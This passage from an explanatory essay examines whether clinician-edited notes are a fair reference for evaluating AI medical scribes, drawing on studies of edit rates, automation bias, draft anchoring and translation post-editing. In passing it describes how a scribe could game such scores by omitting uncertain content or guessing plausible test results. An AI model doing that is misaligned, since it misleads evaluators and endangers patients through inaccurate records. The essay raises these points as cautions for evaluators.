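| Heavy editors | 28 | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | about 0 | 100% |

The finding is how much the groups differed, not how many there were, because the researchers told the algorithm to produce three. On average, heavy editors removed eight times as many lay terms as moderate ones. Cho and colleagues think this probably reflects wholesale restructuring of the drafts.

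Specialty did not clearly explain who belonged to which group. The test for differences between specialties gave a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05 but not high enough to rule out a modest effect. Cho and colleagues suspect that personal style and risk tolerance matter more. If so, a hospital's average edit rate could rise sharply because a few heavy editors had started using the scribe, even if the drafts were as good as before.

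### Information the system never had

A clinician can also have a good reason to change a draft that was as good as its source allowed. Jeong and colleagues developed a way to separate such edits from the rest. They first split the differences between a draft and its edited note into *atomic edits*, each being the smallest change that a clinician made for a single reason. They then classify every atomic edit along three axes:

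- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes medical content. It may correct an error, fill a gap, cut inessential detail, make a statement more specific or alter its certainty. A non-clinical edit changes only wording, grammar or layout.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies only to clinical edits. An edit is *grounded* if the source supports the change.
- **Global or personal.** A *global* edit is one that most clinicians would make if they had the same draft and source.

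In the invented example, Editor A's change to the dose is clinical, grounded and global, because the patient's real dose came up during the visit and any careful doctor would want it in the note. Editor B's abbreviations are non-clinical and personal.

In practice, edits can be hard to sort along these axes. A doctor who softens every diagnosis out of habit makes an edit that is both personal and clinical. Deletions are also hard to classify, because a sentence can be true, present in the source and still not worth keeping. Whether removing it is a global or personal edit depends on what most other doctors would do, which can't be determined from the two texts alone.

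Jeong and colleagues based their estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit on 30,000 visits from more than 50 specialties. In each, a clinician had edited the assessment and plan written by a commercial scribe. A tagging program that used a language model flagged 57% of the notes. One of the authors then checked a random 20 visits by hand and confirmed 80% of the cases. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimate:

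> 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%

The "over 45%" estimate is less precise than it sounds. With only 20 visits checked, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also assumes the tagger missed nothing in the notes it didn't flag, so the real figure could be higher. The estimate applies only to the assessment and plan, where doctors record conclusions they may never have spoken aloud.

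Jeong and colleagues tested their tagger more thoroughly on hospital discharge summaries. For one of the models, it agreed with clinicians in 78% of 150 cases on whether an edit was grounded. It also agreed with them in 18 of 24 cases on whether an edit was clinical, but in only 13 of 25 on whether an edit was global or personal, which is no better than chance. Three nurse practitioners judged each of those 25 edits, and all three agreed on only 16, so a hospital that wanted to ignore personal edits would have trouble identifying them.

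*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, from St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, examined the transcript, draft and edited note for 248 patients. The researchers identified 872 separate additions to the drafts and used an automated method to check whether the transcript already contained the information, even in different words.

| Section | Additions | Not in the transcript |
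|---|---|---|
| History of the current problem | 195 | 37 (19%) |
| Management plan | 193 | 45 (23%) |
| Impression | 154 | 7 (5%) |
| Social history | 113 | 23 (20%) |
| Past medical history | 112 | 19 (17%) |
| Medications | 105 | 19 (18%) |
| Total | 872 | 150 (17%) |

The figure for the impression, the doctor's view of what is wrong, is surprisingly low, since doctors often keep their reasoning to themselves. But these doctors could also dictate to the scribe, so they may have stated their conclusions after leaving the patient.

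The result partly supports using edited notes as a reference. In 83% of cases, the scribe had access to the information the doctor added and could have included it, though some of it may have been optional detail.

At first sight, 17% seems to contradict the estimate of 45%, but the two figures count different things. The Melbourne figure is a share of additions, while the estimate by Jeong and colleagues is a share of notes with at least one ungrounded edit. A note with several additions has several chances to contain one. The Melbourne notes had an average of 3.5 additions each. If every note had that many and the ungrounded ones were scattered at random, the share of notes with at least one would be:

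> 1 − 0.83^3.5 = 48%

The true share in Melbourne was probably lower, because some notes received far more new text than others and the ungrounded additions may have clustered in those notes. The Melbourne researchers also counted only additions, but in all sections of the note, whereas Jeong and colleagues included replacements and deletions but only in the assessment and plan. The two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

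The Melbourne data also come from just 20 doctors who chose to use the scribe. The researchers acknowledge that their automated comparison may have introduced minor errors, and they don't report checking by hand whether it correctly matched added text with the transcript.

Both studies have close ties to companies that sell scribes. The study by Jeong and colleagues has six authors. Five list an affiliation with Abridge, and the sixth acknowledges the company's financial support. NexusMD.ai provided the scribe for the Melbourne study. The lead author advises the company, and three other authors are its chief technology officer, its chief product officer and a medical director. The paper states that the company had no influence on the study, which is hard to reconcile with these authors' roles at the company.

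A vendor has an interest in showing that many edits aren't its software's fault, so the 45% should be read with some caution. This is less of a concern with the Melbourne figure, which reflects badly on the scribe because 722 of the 872 additions were information spoken during the visit that it had left out.

### Training a model on raw edits

Jeong and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model to imitate edited notes. Developers might want to do this because hospitals produce large numbers of edited notes at no extra cost. The experiment also helps test whether edited notes are a good reference, because if edits were nearly all corrections, a model that learned from them should become more accurate.

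Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers simulated them. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, and had three small language models draft the hospital course for thousands of patients from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, then edited each draft, first to match the clinical content of the summary the patient's own clinician had written, and then to match that clinician's style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and considered all of them reasonable.

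Jeong and colleagues then *fine-tuned* each small model, training it further on new examples to produce the edited version from the patient's earlier notes. They used two measures to evaluate summaries for new patients. MEDCON measures how many medical concepts a summary shares with the clinician's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy item of the PDSQI-9, a rating scale for clinical summaries, measures how faithful a summary is to the source, on a scale from 1 to 5.

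| Model | Shared concepts: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After fine-tuning, all three models produced summaries that were closer to what clinicians had written but less faithful to the source. Two other measures of faithfulness also fell for every model. Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 patients, and for eight of the patients they judged the original model's summary better supported by the records than the fine-tuned model's.

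Editor C's note shows the likely cause. The edited note used in training includes an HbA1c of 8.1%, but its source doesn't mention the test. The model can't learn where the number came from, only that notes about patients on metformin tend to include an HbA1c result, so it may start to supply one.

For this comparison, Jeong and colleagues had removed statements from the clinicians' summaries that the earlier notes didn't support, so the rise in shared concepts didn't come from the models inventing the same details as the reference. The models had become better at including what clinicians consider important, but they had also started to invent more, which the agreement score didn't reflect.

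The effect may be smaller in real clinics, because the simulated edits were very heavy. Qwen's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas the physicians at Davis typically changed about 9% of a note. Lighter edits would presumably add fewer unsupported details. Some hospital notes may also be missing from MIMIC-III, which would make true, documented facts look ungrounded. But the ungrounded edits seem to have caused much of the damage, since the models largely stayed faithful when the researchers removed those edits before training.

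The same problem can affect an evaluator who never trains a model. Suppose a hospital compares two AI scribes and prefers the one whose drafts are closer to its clinicians' edited notes. When clinicians add test results that weren't mentioned in the conversation, a scribe that guesses plausible results will sometimes match them, so it can score higher on those additions than a scribe that includes only what was said.

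## Errors that clinicians leave in the note

Errors that the clinician overlooks make an AI draft look better than it is. They remain in both the draft and the edited note, so edit rate, ROUGE and BERTScore count them as agreement. Unnecessary and ungrounded edits have the opposite effect and make the draft look worse than it is.

In the invented example, the edit rate was 13% for Editor A, who corrected both errors, and 0% for Editor D, who corrected neither. If Editor A had noticed only the dose, the rate would have been 7%. The draft has the same two errors in each case, so a less careful editor makes the scribe look better.

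### Fewer errors or less checking?

Apart from edits that clinicians make for other reasons, the amount of correction depends on two things:

> corrections per note = errors per draft × share of errors that the editor catches

An evaluator who has only the drafts and the edited notes can count the corrections, but can't tell how many errors the editors missed. Suppose that two hospitals use different scribes:

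| | Errors per draft | Share caught | Corrections per note | Errors left in the edited note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 4 | 25% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Hospital 2 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Hospital 1's scribe makes twice as many errors, but its drafts receive fewer corrections and so appear to be better.

A hospital that monitors a single scribe has the same problem if its clinicians become less careful. If drafts average two errors each, and clinicians catch 60% of them when the scribe is new but 40% a year later, corrections fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per note. The scribe would appear to have improved by a third when it hadn't changed. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes clinicians edit heavily and how many they leave untouched, to detect changes in vigilance. A sudden rise in untouched notes would be worth investigating, but it could also mean that the scribe had improved.

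Whether clinicians catch an error also depends on what kind it is. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that AI errors may be harder to detect in routine review than clinicians' own because they stand out less. If a software update replaced garbled sentences with fluent but false ones, clinicians would probably make fewer corrections, and the edit rate would fall without any gain in accuracy.

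### Two figures from the Davis pilot

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, the scribe's vendor could supply editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians had left 143 of those 960 (14.9%) unedited. Separately, physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own visits and found that 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Together, these figures don't show how many serious errors remained in the final notes.

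The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft contained an incorrect instruction for the patient to continue the current dose of metformin.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) cites the pilot as an example of how doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The pilot doesn't show this, though it may be true. Multiplying the percentage of notes signed without edits by the percentage of drafts with a serious error would suggest that physicians signed about 0.8% of notes with a serious error and no edits, but the calculation isn't valid because the percentages come from different samples. The 960 notes were the ones for which the vendor happened to have editing data, while the 356 drafts came from days on which physicians had agreed to do assessments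 and included specialties with no editing data.

Even with a single sample, the multiplication would be valid only if physicians were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as a sound one. They may have left drafts unedited because they read them and found nothing wrong. In the quality assessment, 68% of drafts received full marks, so good drafts could easily account for all the unedited notes.

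An edit also does not prove that the clinician checked the whole note. A clinician can rewrite the history without reading the plan, or correct a metformin dose in the history and leave the wrong dose in the plan. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, mapped the facts in a set of notes that they had checked against transcripts, and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

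The 5.3% is also uncertain. The physicians typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, and nobody compared it with a recording. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true share may be higher. It may also be lower, because they judged severity by their own standards and another reviewer might have considered some of the errors less serious.

An outside audit also leaves it unclear how many errors reach the clinician. When Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, the share of sampled notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the review standard.

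### What physicians caught in dictated notes

Measuring what review catches requires comparing signed notes with what was said. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) did this for 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made a new transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

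They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| | Speech recognition | After the transcriptionist | After the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
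| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, credits "human review" with reducing the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. It doesn't mention the transcriptionists, who account for most of that reduction. Of the 121 notes that had all their clinically significant errors removed, transcriptionists had corrected 106 before the physicians saw them.

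The physicians' review reduced the clinically significant errors from 41 to 21. They might have caught more in the raw text, because the transcriptionists had presumably removed the most obvious mistakes. But drafts from AI scribes also read smoothly, so the cleaned-up text is probably the better comparison. The physicians also had the advantage of having dictated the notes themselves, although half of them took almost a day or longer to sign after the text came back.

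Some errors were much more likely to survive than others:

| Type of error | Before the physician's review | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical words | 31 | 12 | −61% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | −24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | −18% |
| Medication | 15 | 6 | −60% |
| Diagnosis | 21 | 18 | −14% |
| Physical examination | 15 | 15 | 0% |

The first three rows group errors by form and the last three by subject, so the same error can appear twice. The numbers by subject are small, and a few badly flawed notes could explain the result for examinations. The physicians may also have introduced new errors, which would hide some of their corrections.

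Still, the pattern makes sense, because anyone who reads a nonsensical sentence can see that it is wrong, while an inserted "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning and still leave it reading normally. If AI scribes mainly make the second kind of error, physicians may catch a smaller share of the scribes' mistakes than they did of dictation mistakes.

### Why clinicians miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook its mistakes. Clinicians are susceptible to it when they use ambient scribes, according to 2025 Australian safety guidance quoted in the Medical Economics commentary.

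Clinicians may also miss errors because they don't remember the visit well. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points to the *generation effect*, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who reads a scribe's note may therefore recall the patient less well than one who writes the note. This would weaken the treating clinician's main advantage as an editor, which is firsthand knowledge of the visit.

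The experiment at New York University by Small and colleagues is often taken as evidence of automation bias. Residents edited AI-written and physician-written summaries, and eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing which had come from the AI system. Two doctors judged each of the 100 pairs, for a total of 200 evaluations.

| Which edited version had fewer false or invented statements? | Share of evaluations |
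|---|---|
| The one that began as a physician's summary | 26.0% |
| The one that began as an AI draft | 9.5% |
| No difference | 64.5% |

The AI summaries needed less editing, but the senior doctors were more likely to judge them less accurate after editing. Most of the differences were slight, and the doctors also found the edited AI summaries more complete. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at the amount of editing would have ranked the summaries in the wrong order for accuracy.

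In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, lead author William Small warns that an AI system can convince clinicians that its text is correct. But the residents in the experiment did not know which summaries an AI system had written, so trust in AI can explain the result only if they guessed. Polished writing might have made them less careful in the same way.

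The AI drafts may also simply have started with more errors. We can't rule this out because the senior doctors never rated the summaries before editing. The residents could have removed the same proportion of errors from both kinds of summary and still left more in the AI versions.

Hospitals and regulators nonetheless rely heavily on this kind of review. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. In those 13, the clinician's check is the central safeguard. But the documents don't define what clinicians need to detect invented content or omissions during a visit. Atiku recommends protected time for review.

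*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use ambient AI, points out that clinician review is a safeguard only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. It concludes that the published evidence addresses neither condition, because studies of deployed scribes have concentrated on time and workload.

### Are omissions harder to notice?

O'Kane and colleagues argue that a doctor can question a false statement in the text, but can notice an omission only by remembering the fact and realising that it is missing. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports similar advice from an expert who considers omissions harder to spot because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

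If clinicians rarely noticed omissions, it would be a serious problem for edited notes, because omissions are common. They made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues cite, although only 23% in their own audit. If clinicians usually missed them, an AI scribe could improve its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong.

The evidence on human reviewers is less clear than the argument. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about equally well with omissions and false statements. This direct test suggests that reviewers can miss most errors of both kinds, although messages differ from visit notes and a doctor who has just seen the patient might do better.

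The dictation study doesn't show that omissions are especially hard to catch either, since the number of missing words fell slightly more than the number of added words. But a word missing from a dictated sentence is easier to notice than a symptom missing from a summary, because the sentence may no longer make sense.

Most of what the emergency doctors in Melbourne added had come up in the conversation, so they clearly noticed many omissions, but their additions can't show how many they missed. They may also have left some gaps on purpose, because a good note doesn't repeat everything the patient said.

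AI reviewers have a much clearer weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of checked notes by removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. They had an AI model assess each flawed copy and its correct counterpart against the transcript, using eight setups.

| Flaw in the copy | Pairs of notes | Correct note preferred |
|---|---|---|
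| Added or changed fact | 202 | 79–94% |
| Missing fact | 293 | 50–63% |

Guessing would score 50%, with ties counted as half. The task would be harder in real use because the AI model would have no correct version to compare the note with. The best alternative method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the correct ones.

A hospital therefore can't assume that the clinician missed nothing just because an AI model checked the edited note for completeness and flagged no problems.

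### What clinicians say about their own checking

Surveys give some idea of how often clinicians check AI text, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a hospital and its affiliated university in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries.

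On average, these regular users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line. People tend to overstate careful habits, so the true figure may be lower. Of the 56 users, 36 had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care.

In a survey about general chatbots, not ambient scribes, people who trusted the tools more tended to check less, with a correlation of −0.31. Trust may lead people to skip checks, but people who skip checks also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these two explanations.

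Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025 and found 141 who were using AI scribes. 41% of these users said they corrected nearly all of their AI-generated notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. If both groups used the same scribe, comparing its drafts with the edited notes would make it look far better in the second group.

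The survey can't show whether the doctors who made few corrections had better drafts or read them less carefully. Frequent corrections don't prove careful checking either. Almost half the doctors (44%) said they found errors in 10% to 30% of notes, so some of those who changed nearly every note were probably editing for style as well.

### Do editors in a study catch more?

Supporters of edited notes can reply that review doesn't have to be perfect, and that an evaluator can hire editors who have more time and access to the recording. The best evidence for this comes from the transcriptionists in the dictation study, whose job was to correct text. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41.

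Checking an AI scribe's note is harder, however, because the editor has to compare a summary with a whole conversation and decide which missing facts matter. A transcriptionist only compares words with a dictation that the doctor meant to become the note.

Even people looking specifically for errors miss some. In the dictation study, two annotators independently checked the same 33 notes. Between them they marked 329 errors, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were trivial, but 32 involved clinical information. A second editor would therefore probably find problems that the first missed.

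*ACI-BENCH* offers a more direct test, because experts checked and rewrote its reference notes for research. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 45 of these notes with the transcripts and told the models not to penalize valid paraphrases. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 7.1. They also examined 53 notes from PriMock57, a collection of mock consultations in British primary care. Those notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies, more than half of which were missing facts.

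Editors probably made fewer mistakes than these counts suggest. A clinician may leave out a fact on purpose, and the team that built *ACI-BENCH* deliberately kept some details that the conversation didn't support. The counts also come from a paper whose lead author works for Composo, an AI evaluation company with a commercial interest in showing that existing checks are inadequate.

The problem remains under a much stricter standard. In the audit of commercial scribes, a strict second review confirmed only about one in ten suspected errors. If the same proportion of the discrepancies in *ACI-BENCH* were confirmed, its reference notes would still average about 0.7 material errors each, even though experts edited them far more carefully than a clinic usually can.

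## How the draft shapes the note it is judged against

When clinicians edit a draft, they leave in the errors they overlook, but they also keep most of its correct sentences, the order of those sentences, and the draft's selection of content. The draft and the edited note therefore match partly because one was made from the other.

The invented visit shows how large this effect can be. Editor A's note and a terse note by a doctor who never saw the draft ("Reports CP. Metformin 1 g BID. OA knee.") are both correct. The original draft, which contains two errors, scores 0.87 on ROUGE-1 against Editor A's note and 0.17 against the terse one.

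### What clinicians take over from a draft

The draft's effect is easiest to measure in length. In *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), physicians answered patients' messages both by hand and by editing AI drafts. The replies they wrote by hand averaged 34 words. The AI drafts averaged 169 words, and the edited versions 160.

At those lengths, a draft can score at most 0.33 on ROUGE-1 against a handwritten reply, because most of its words have nothing to match, but up to 0.97 against an edited one. The physicians wrote far less on their own, so they evidently didn't think a reply needed 160 words, yet they didn't cut the drafts down.

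When Small and colleagues had residents edit summaries from New York University, the draft influenced the edited version less. Before editing, the AI summaries averaged 282 words and the physicians' summaries 226. After editing, they averaged 237 and 207, so editing removed a little under half of the difference.

The draft's wording may also persist through editing. Zhou and colleagues found that edited passages still differed between AI vendors in how often they contained hedges. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to vendors, so differences between the clinicians or their patients could explain this result.

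### Six physicians in Seoul

The most direct evidence on clinical notes comes from a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a tool they had built by training a small Llama model on 592 of the emergency department's own cases. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 other cases in a simulated health record. After an hour's break, they edited an AI draft for each of the same cases, presented in a new random order.

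This produced 300 manual notes and 300 edited ones. The researchers then used each edited note as the reference and scored both the draft and the same physician's manual note against it.

| Text scored against the edited note | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Same physician's manual note | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The edited notes were closer to the AI system's text than to what the physicians had written about the same patients earlier that day. If the edited notes were the standard, the physicians' own writing would fall further short of it than the AI system's text.

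One physician was an exception. Against this physician's edited notes, the drafts scored 0.54 on ROUGE-L and the manual notes scored 0.59, a difference small enough to be chance. Since every physician edited the same 50 drafts, the drafts must have averaged about 0.89 against the other five physicians' edited notes, so their score depended on who edited them.

Three senior emergency physicians, who had written none of the notes, then rated all three versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

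| | AI draft | Edited note | Manual note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical utility | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

On these figures, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. A draft scored against the edited note would lose marks for including content the raters thought worth keeping.

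That result is shaky, though, because each draft came up six times, once for every physician who had edited it, and the raters may have started to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first 50 sets of notes, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. The raters also agreed least about correctness, with a coefficient of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Editing probably made little difference to how correct these notes were.

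The drafts needed little correction. An audit of all 50 found six with omissions and one with invented content, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the invented treatment, and the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. But a single error is almost no evidence of how often invented content survives editing, since one of six edited notes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

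The physicians always wrote by hand first and edited second. At the median writing times, they saw each case again after one to two and a half hours. Song and colleagues acknowledge that having seen the cases before may have helped the physicians, which could explain some of the drop in median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

Because of this order, the similarity scores probably understate the main finding. A physician who remembers their own wording is likely to restore some of it while editing, making the edited note more similar to the manual one. With a longer break, the gap between 0.83 and 0.69 might have been wider. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect, since a physician who has just written 50 notes may change less of the draft.

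A trial in Kyoto avoided the problem by randomly assigning physicians either to edit drafts or to write from scratch. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians documented six simulated eye patients. Specialists rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing its origin.

| | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written from scratch |
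|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Discharge referral | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Editing clearly helped here. The Kyoto tool used a small, fast model to fill in templates, and its drafts seem to have left more to fix. Only one specialist rated each case, so we don't know whether others would have agreed, and the hospital's eye department had helped to develop the tool. Still, the contrast with Seoul suggests that an edited note is a better guide to a draft's faults when the draft has many. When the draft is good, much of the difference between it and the edited note reflects how the editor likes to write.

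### Two equally good systems

Dependence does the most damage when an evaluator compares systems. Suppose that two scribes document the invented visit, and that each makes the same single error, a dose of 500 mg instead of 1000 mg:

- **System A:** "Patient reports chest pain. Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily. Knee pain due to osteoarthritis."
- **System B:** "Reports pain in the chest. Metformin 500 mg BID, no change. Osteoarthritis causing knee pain."

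A careful editor corrects the dose in each draft and changes nothing else. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, with edit rates in brackets:

| Reference | System A's draft | System B's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Edited from System A | 0.93 (7%) | 0.53 (87%) |
| Edited from System B | 0.53 (87%) | 0.93 (7%) |

The editor edited perfectly both times and the drafts are equally accurate, so the ranking depends only on which system's drafts the editor started from. If System B had got the dose right, its score against the note edited from System A would rise only to 0.60, and a faultless draft would still score far below a faulty one. BERTScore would narrow the gap, but in Seoul it also gave higher scores to the text that the physicians had started from.

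A hospital would have this problem if it used one scribe for a year and then tested a rival against the edited notes from that year. An equivalent problem arose at Amazon's translation service, which had many human corrections of an older system's English-to-Hindi translations and a newer model that was better in most respects. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) compared both systems' output with the human-corrected versions of 24,220 short texts. The average edit rate was 43% for the older system and 52% for the newer one. The older output was closer to the correction in 55% of cases, and the newer output in 24%.

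The researchers selected corrections that modernised the style, so these editors probably changed more than usual. With lighter editing, the older system's advantage might well be larger.

They then trained the newer model in several ways and tested each version on 5,000 other texts. An AI judge checked the translations for seven kinds of fault without using the corrected versions. BLEU and the edit rate measured how close the translations were to the corrected versions.

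| Newer model | Change in texts passing all seven checks | BLEU | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 37.4 | 51.6% |
| Trained to imitate the corrections | +1.8 points | 45.8 | 50.2% |
| Trained with Amazon's new method | +14.9 points | 36.4 | 53.5% |

The version that improved most on the quality checks moved further away from the corrected translations. Professional translators who checked a sample found a similar improvement, of 13.8 points. But much of the improvement was in style, such as using everyday loanwords where the older translations had formal Hindi, and the share of texts that passed the AI judge's accuracy check fell by 5.4 points. The size of the reversal is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that cares mainly about accuracy. With clinical notes too, though, a model can get better by its developers' criteria while its score against old edits gets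 worse.

The edited note's dependence on the draft matters less to a hospital that follows one scribe over time, because the agreement it creates is present every month. If the hospital wants to track how much work the drafts leave for clinicians, comparing each draft with its edited version is even an advantage. In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton (2019) found that comparing a machine translation with its edited version tracked editing effort better than human quality ratings did. Comparisons with independent translations tracked it worst.

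A change in who does the editing can still mislead the hospital. If someone who edited like the sixth physician in Seoul had replaced one of the five typical ones, the average ROUGE-L score would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.77, even with the same drafts.

The opposite can happen too, and it's harder to notice. If a software update made the drafts twice as long and clinicians put up with it, much as the physicians did with the 169-word replies to patients, the edited notes would grow too, and the edit rate might hardly change.

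### Machine wording in edited translations

Translation researchers have looked more closely at which features of a draft survive editing. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations people wrote from scratch. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In all six comparisons, machine translations had the least variety, human translations had the most, and edited translations fell in between.

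Editors removed much more of the difference in some texts than in others. In subtitles translated from English into German, variety was 10.9% lower in the raw machine output than in the human translations, and 3.9% lower after editing. In news translated from German into English, it was 2.9% lower before editing and 2.1% lower after, so most of the difference remained. Toral suggests that seeing the machine's version primes translators, which leaves its "footprint" in the edited text.

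The human translations weren't ideal for this comparison. Volunteers had translated the subtitles, while professionals had edited the machine output. For one of the news collections, people had translated the Czech originals, but the machines had translated versions in other languages. Limited vocabulary also isn't necessarily a fault in a medical note, where consistent terms can help the reader. The finding matters here because traits of the machine output remained after professionals edited it.

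In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) measured how much a draft's influence on its edited version affects edit rates. Nine professional translators edited the output of nine systems for the same 603 sentences, so each sentence had nine edited versions. Each also had one independent translation.

| Reference | Edit rate, Dutch to German | Edit rate, Romanian to Italian |
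|---|---|---|
| The system's own edited version | 30% | 31% |
| Independent translation | 66% | 62% |
| Closest of the nine edited versions | 24% | 24% |

Edit rates against another system's edited version fell between those in the first two rows. For about a third of the sentences, a system's output was closer to another system's edited version than to its own. Starting the edit from a system's output therefore gives that system a strong advantage, but not a decisive one in every sentence. The independent translation was never the closest.

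Bentivogli and colleagues see this as an advantage of edited references. They argue that even another system's edited output is a sounder reference than an independent translation, because it penalizes fewer acceptable differences in wording. That's reasonable for estimating how many faults one system has. But a reference that began as machine output also favours machines in general over people who write from scratch, as the Seoul physicians did with their manual notes.

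### Do human raters lean towards the reference too?

An evaluator could replace the metric with a reader who knows that "BID" and "twice daily" mean the same thing. Such readers may also favour text that resembles the reference, but this is disputed.

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 20 English speakers rate 100 machine translations of Chinese text. The raters worked in four groups, each with a different professional translation as its reference, and scored how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation conveyed. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 on a scale of 1 to 5.

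Fomicheva and Specia had raters score the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" against different reference translations. It averaged 3.4 among raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 among those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". The researchers had deliberately chosen sentences that were much closer to some references than to others, so the choice of reference should affect scores less in ordinary text.

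A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found errors in the statistics. Correcting the confidence intervals eliminated the evidence for bias. The difference between the group averages wasn't convincing either, because it was 0.76 points, while raters who shared one reference differed by up to 0.97.

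Ma and colleagues also ran a new test, in which people rated the same translations once against an independent reference and once against an edited version of the machine's output. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89. BLEU scores based on the independent references correlated at only 0.40 with the ratings made against the edited output. They conclude that BLEU is clearly biased towards the reference but that people show no significant sign of such a bias.

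This test assumes that the edited version differs from the machine's output only where the machine was wrong, which is the point in doubt. Bentivogli and colleagues had a better comparison, because some raters saw the original sentence and others saw the independent translation. Ratings correlated with the output's distance from that translation at −0.36 among raters who saw it and at about −0.2 among those who saw the original. People do seem to favour output that resembles the reference, though probably much less than word-matching metrics do. A doctor who sees the edited note while rating a draft may therefore score the draft higher than one who has only the transcript.

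### Was the draft simply good enough?

Supporters of edited notes can answer that clinicians, who are free to change anything, keep a draft's wording because nothing is wrong with it. On this view, a high match between the draft and the edited note isn't a distortion.

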